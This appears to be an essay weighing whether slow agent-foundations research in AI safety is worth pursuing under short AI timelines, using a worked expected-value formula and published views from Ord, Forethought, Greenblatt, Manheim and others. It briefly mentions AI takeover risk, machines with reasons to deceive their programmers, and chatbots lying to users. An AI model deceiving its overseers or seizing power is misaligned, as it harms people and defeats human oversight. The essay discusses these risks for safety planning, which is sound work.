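Theorists would also have to write down much more. An AI that starts from Wentworth's published work will lack anything he has explained only in conversation, however intelligent it is. It will also lack the failed attempts that, as Benson-Tilsen noted, mathematicians leave out when they publish a proof. Leaving them out saves human readers time, but failed attempts may be the most useful thing a theorist could provide to an AI that proves theorems easily but chooses questions badly. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right,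 theorists have about a year to write them down.

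## Dividing effort between early and late arrival of advanced AI

Nesov argued that unfinished theory keeps some of its value if AGI comes early. He didn't estimate how much, or compare it with what the same people could achieve on faster projects. Anyone dividing money or working hours between slow and fast research needs both numbers. A simple formula shows how they combine:

V = Σ over t of P(t) · L(t) · [F(t) + (1 − F(t)) · h]

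V is the expected value of a slow project, such as a theory of agents. P(t) is the probability that advanced AI arrives at time t. L(t) is leverage, or how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if AI arrives at t. F(t) is the probability that the theorists have finished by t, and h is the share of the finished theory's value that unfinished work has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will arrive in 3, 10 or 25 years, and that leverage is 1 in each case. The theorists have no chance of finishing in 3 years, a 20% chance in 10 and a 60% chance in 25. A forecaster gives the three dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If unfinished theory is worthless (h = 0), then:

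V = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18

The forecaster then changes the probabilities to 80%, 15% and 5%, and V falls by two thirds, to 0.06. If unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value (h = 0.1), V falls only from about 0.26 to 0.15, and the share of V that comes from unfinished work rises from about 30% to about 60%. So the sooner people expect AI, the more the case for slow theory depends on h, which nobody has measured. Charbel-Raphaël's guess that short timelines make theory ten times less useful would put h at about 0.1 in the three-year case.

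The formula leaves out the value of the best alternative project, which is the most important consideration. Suppose the theorists could instead do safety work that is sure to be ready within three years and is worth 0.15 on the same scale. Under the first forecast, the theory is the better choice for either value of h. Under the second, it is clearly worse if h is 0 and almost exactly as good if h is 0.1. Whether the theorists should carry on therefore depends on how V compares with the value of the alternative, not just on whether V is low or above zero.

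The example makes other simplifications. It uses the same h throughout, though 20 years of work would presumably give an AI successor a better start than three years would. It counts a finished theory at full value even if nobody who builds AGI uses it. It treats the forecast as fixed, though a halt to AI development would make later dates more likely. A funder considering one more grant also needs to know what extra work would add, which depends on how many people are already doing it, as Benson-Tilsen's argument about portfolios shows.

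### Two early attempts

In 2014, long before ChatGPT, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote about the timing of such work for the Global Priorities Project. He thought that early research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. People who start early may choose the wrong danger or method, or struggle with something that later tools would make easy. Ord called this nearsightedness, and recommended recruiting people and raising money first.

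Ord's main reason for starting deep research early was serial depth, the same point Soares made about serial time. He was also least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. Soares's hypothetical blocks of research took 25 years. Business projects are a poor guide to how long new concepts take to develop, but neither man had much evidence.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the question into a calculation. He compared work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it arrives 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount, so an extra hour is worth less the more hours other people will put in. The value of work for early arrival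 relative to late arrival is:

v(soon) / v(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work is likely to be, and r is the total effort the problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues, and the medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Early arrival was much less likely, but work aimed at it was still about three times as valuable because few people would have time to do any. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, work aimed at late arrival was about 50% more valuable.

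He concluded that work for early arrival and work for late arrival were of similar value, and leaned slightly towards more work on early arrival. The guesses hardly support a stronger conclusion, because multiplying the lowest guess for each ratio makes work for early arrival about an eighth as valuable as work for late arrival, while multiplying the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable.

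His reasoning may now favour the opposite side. In 2015 hardly anyone was preparing for AI before 2035, but many safety researchers now are, which raises the value of an extra hour spent preparing for late arrival. The logarithm also fits serial work badly. Extra effort on a theory that needs 25 years achieves very little if AI arrives in three, however few people are working on it.

### Forethought's three scenarios

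Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares the leverage of effort aimed at worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably automates it first, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, society has had a decade to get used to AI, and China may be in the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

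People often argue that effort goes further if advanced AI arrives early, because fewer people will be prepared and the risk of an AI takeover will be higher. Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future without one would go well. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of that future.

Each of them estimated that value by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that the world avoids catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, that enough people with good values have power, and that they don't then go wrong in working out what they value or in bargaining with others.

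| Scenario | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.)

Taylor estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimates 1.54 times. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 points by Taylor's estimate, or 1.5 by MacAskill's. The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because a few people might seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence.

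Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably pass this test and should concentrate on early arrival. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend large sums well quickly, and they should plan for dates closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for 2045.

Taylor and MacAskill call several of their numbers "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Their absolute figures differ by a factor of three to five. They think the method matters more than the results, which seems right.

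Forethought doesn't discuss agent foundations. Its advice to researchers assumes that their work can help by 2027, and a slow theory could help by then only if researchers handed it to AI. A theorist who can't do faster work should therefore plan for 2035. But the extra leverage is small compared with the recent change in forecasts. In the invented example, the probability of AI arriving in ten years fell by half, and multiplying the leverage in that case by 1.5 would recover only half of the loss.

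### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord (2026) returned to the subject on 19 March with *Broad Timelines*, which argued that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts still disagree, and many are very unsure themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. But he gave such AI only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

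Ord himself gave a median arrival date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range was 3 to 100 years.

He gave AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a new book takes to have an effect, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next. He thought people concerned about AI probably undervalue some slow projects, including foundational research, but that governments were doing too little to prepare for early arrival.

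The one-fifth loss of value estimated for books is too low for most theory. On Ord's own forecast, a theory that takes until 2038 loses half its value, and one that takes 25 years loses more than half. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, either would lose most of its value unless unfinished work is useful. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, before METR's report on the speed of progress at Anthropic, Ord still gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

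Ord also expects that if advanced AI arrives late, the world will look very different by then. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had published the transformer. He therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about plans that suit only present conditions. This favours work like Kosoy's, which doesn't depend on how today's systems learn, over theory tied to one kind of network.

### The case for planning on early arrival anyway

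Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Ord's essay in a comment but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought effort achieves more if advanced AI arrives early, because that scenario is more dangerous and more neglected, and people can aim their work better when little will have changed by then. Another reason he gave is that thinking about the near future tends to make people more realistic.

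In the invented example, the theory and the faster project were worth almost the same under the second forecast with h = 0.1. If leverage is three times as high when AI arrives in three years, the theory is worth about 0.31 and the faster project 0.39. Both gain, but the theory gains less because it would still be unfinished when AI arrived and would lack most of its value.

Greenblatt also argued that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. This seems right for skills and organisations, since a team that has spent three years testing language models can move on to something else. It is less convincing for theory, because three years of testing would not replace the first three years of a research programme whose steps must be done in order. Greenblatt gave no examples, so it is unclear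 how broadly he meant the claim to apply. One reader also doubted that planning for early arrival does so little harm, since AI companies justify racing ahead by saying that powerful AI is coming soon anyway.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighed many of the same considerations and tentatively agreed with Greenblatt. He suggested planning for something like the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that advanced AI has arrived. On Ord's forecast, that date falls between 2031 and 2038. A theorist with a ten-year project might just finish by then, but one who needs 25 years would not.

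Delaney also explains how people who agree on when advanced AI is likely to arrive can reasonably prioritise different work. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should work on that case. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain should expect the few good outcomes to come mostly from late arrival, and may do better by preparing for it. Benson-Tilsen reasons in the second way. Delaney adds that people can usually switch to long-term plans if AI turns out to be far away, but that some of those plans involve serial work and need an early start.

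### Money and skills

David Manheim defended mathematical safety research on different grounds in 2023, in response to Yudkowsky's view that too little time remained for it to have much effect. Manheim called that view premature at best.

His case depended partly on what theorists and their funders would otherwise do. Funders would have less reason to pay for mathematics if money for work on language models were scarce, and mathematicians might do more good in deep learning if they were equally good at it. He thought neither condition held. In the formula, theory has to beat only the best alternative for a particular grant or person, which may be much less valuable than the best project in the field.

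There is still some reason to think that a grant to a theorist would take little from anyone else. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes automated by 2027, a shortage of skilled people will hold safety work back more than a shortage of money. One of Manheim's readers also noted that theory is cheap because it needs no large computers. Yet Kosoy's public appeal and the former MIRI team's applications brought in little, so money may be plentiful in the field as a whole without reaching theorists.

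The argument about skills has weakened since 2023. AI can now do much of the programming that once kept mathematicians out of experimental work, but Kirgis and colleagues found it poor at judging which ideas deserve more effort. A theorist with good judgement might therefore have more to offer experimental research than Manheim assumed. Some theorists would still be far better at theory, but they can't assume this.

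Manheim also called mathematical work low-risk, since it was among the safety research least likely to make AI more capable. A sympathetic reader was less sure, and had kept several ideas about agents private for over a year because they seemed useful for building better AI. When another reader asked whether language models might speed up the theory, Manheim replied that they would probably speed up capabilities research just as much. He would count that as a net loss, so Nesov's defence does little to support his.

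### Where agent foundations would help

Funders need to know in which futures the theory would make a difference. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd (2024) explained a $25,000 donation to an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. He thought some of the basic research it supported had a low chance of succeeding, but might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder, or AGI took longer, than he expected.

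In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a reader named James doubted that this kind of insurance would work. He argued that the outcome depends mainly on "takeoff", the speed at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. All the prominent alignment methods rely on a slow takeoff, he said, because it makes alignment much easier, and AI developers will use those methods even if a better theory exists. People will therefore probably be fine without the theory if takeoff is slow, and will die with it unused if takeoff is fast. He saw two exceptions, both unlikely: evidence strong enough to make developers stop, or a theory that beats the easy methods even in a slow takeoff.

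Kidd replied that agent foundations seemed most useful in two situations. In one, progress towards AGI stalls and theorists have time to design reliable agents. In the other, people build AI that is aligned well enough to do research, agree to postpone superintelligence, and use the AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. Existing theory would then help people judge what the AI produced.

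James found the second situation more persuasive. As for the first, he thought people should wait until they know they have more time before starting work that needs it. But waiting uses up some of that time. In the second forecast of the invented example, with h at 0, starting five years late lowers V from 0.06 to about 0.03, if the theorists' chance of finishing rises steadily between the dates given. They would have had five years for other work, so James may still be right, but a delay sets back serial research far more than it would set back a project that could hire more people later.

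James wasn't sure how much theorists could help in the second situation. If the remaining work mostly applies existing concepts, people who know those concepts could supervise much of it. But if it requires a series of new concepts, each further from anything people understand, theorists might soon be unable to judge the AI's work. They have never supervised an AI through several new concepts in a row, so nobody knows how quickly that would happen.

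### The record so far

Slow theoretical research has produced few clear successes in AI safety. Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, wrote in the same discussion that she had not been entirely happy with its research after the first two years. She had seen many promising theories fail to produce anything useful because researchers had no feedback from the world on whether they were making progress. She remained enthusiastic about theory, but wanted theorists to turn their ideas into predictions about real systems.

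Manifund's *PIBBSS affiliate program funding*, an appeal for donations, cites one of the best examples, a 2024 result by Adam Shai and colleagues. They used computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must keep track of to predict its surroundings as well as possible. When a hidden process produces a sequence of symbols, an ideal predictor revises its beliefs about the process's state as it sees each symbol, and those beliefs form a definite geometric pattern. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict such sequences and found this pattern inside the network.

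This is a success for theory, since the researchers used the mathematics to work out what to look for. But physicists had been developing computational mechanics since the 1980s for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and the finding doesn't by itself make any AI safer. It suggests that an old theory can become useful quickly once somebody finds the right system to test it on. It is much weaker evidence about whether a new theory of agents would be ready within ten years.

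Manheim claimed a broader influence, writing that many machine-learning researchers were studying safety problems that theorists had identified years earlier. Deception is a plausible example. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 about machines with reasons to deceive their programmers, and Chen and colleagues tried to reduce deception in language models in 2026. But chatbots that lie to their users would have attracted attention anyway. The theorists deserve credit only for the work their warning sped up or improved, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

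The influence is also indirect. *How theory can help AI safety*, from the research group Dovetail, admits that it is very hard to trace a path from papers on category theory to changes in the code that programmers at OpenAI write. A theory might change which experiments people run, and those experiments might change a training method several years later. The engineers who use that method may never have heard of the theory. This makes it easy for theorists to claim too much credit and for critics to give them none.

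Examples from older sciences don't settle the matter. Adam Scholl, another participant in the PIBBSS discussion, found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon relying on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, who helped lead PIBBSS, answered that Carnot and Shannon surely benefited from the industrial technology around them. Both could be right, because a theorist can learn from existing machines without testing each idea on one.

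In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) also argues for theory by pointing to steam engines, which people needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters. The comparison is better evidence that theory is valuable than that it will arrive in time. Carnot published his theory in 1824, more than a century after the first commercial steam engines, and engineers could wait that long because an exploding boiler killed only the people near it.
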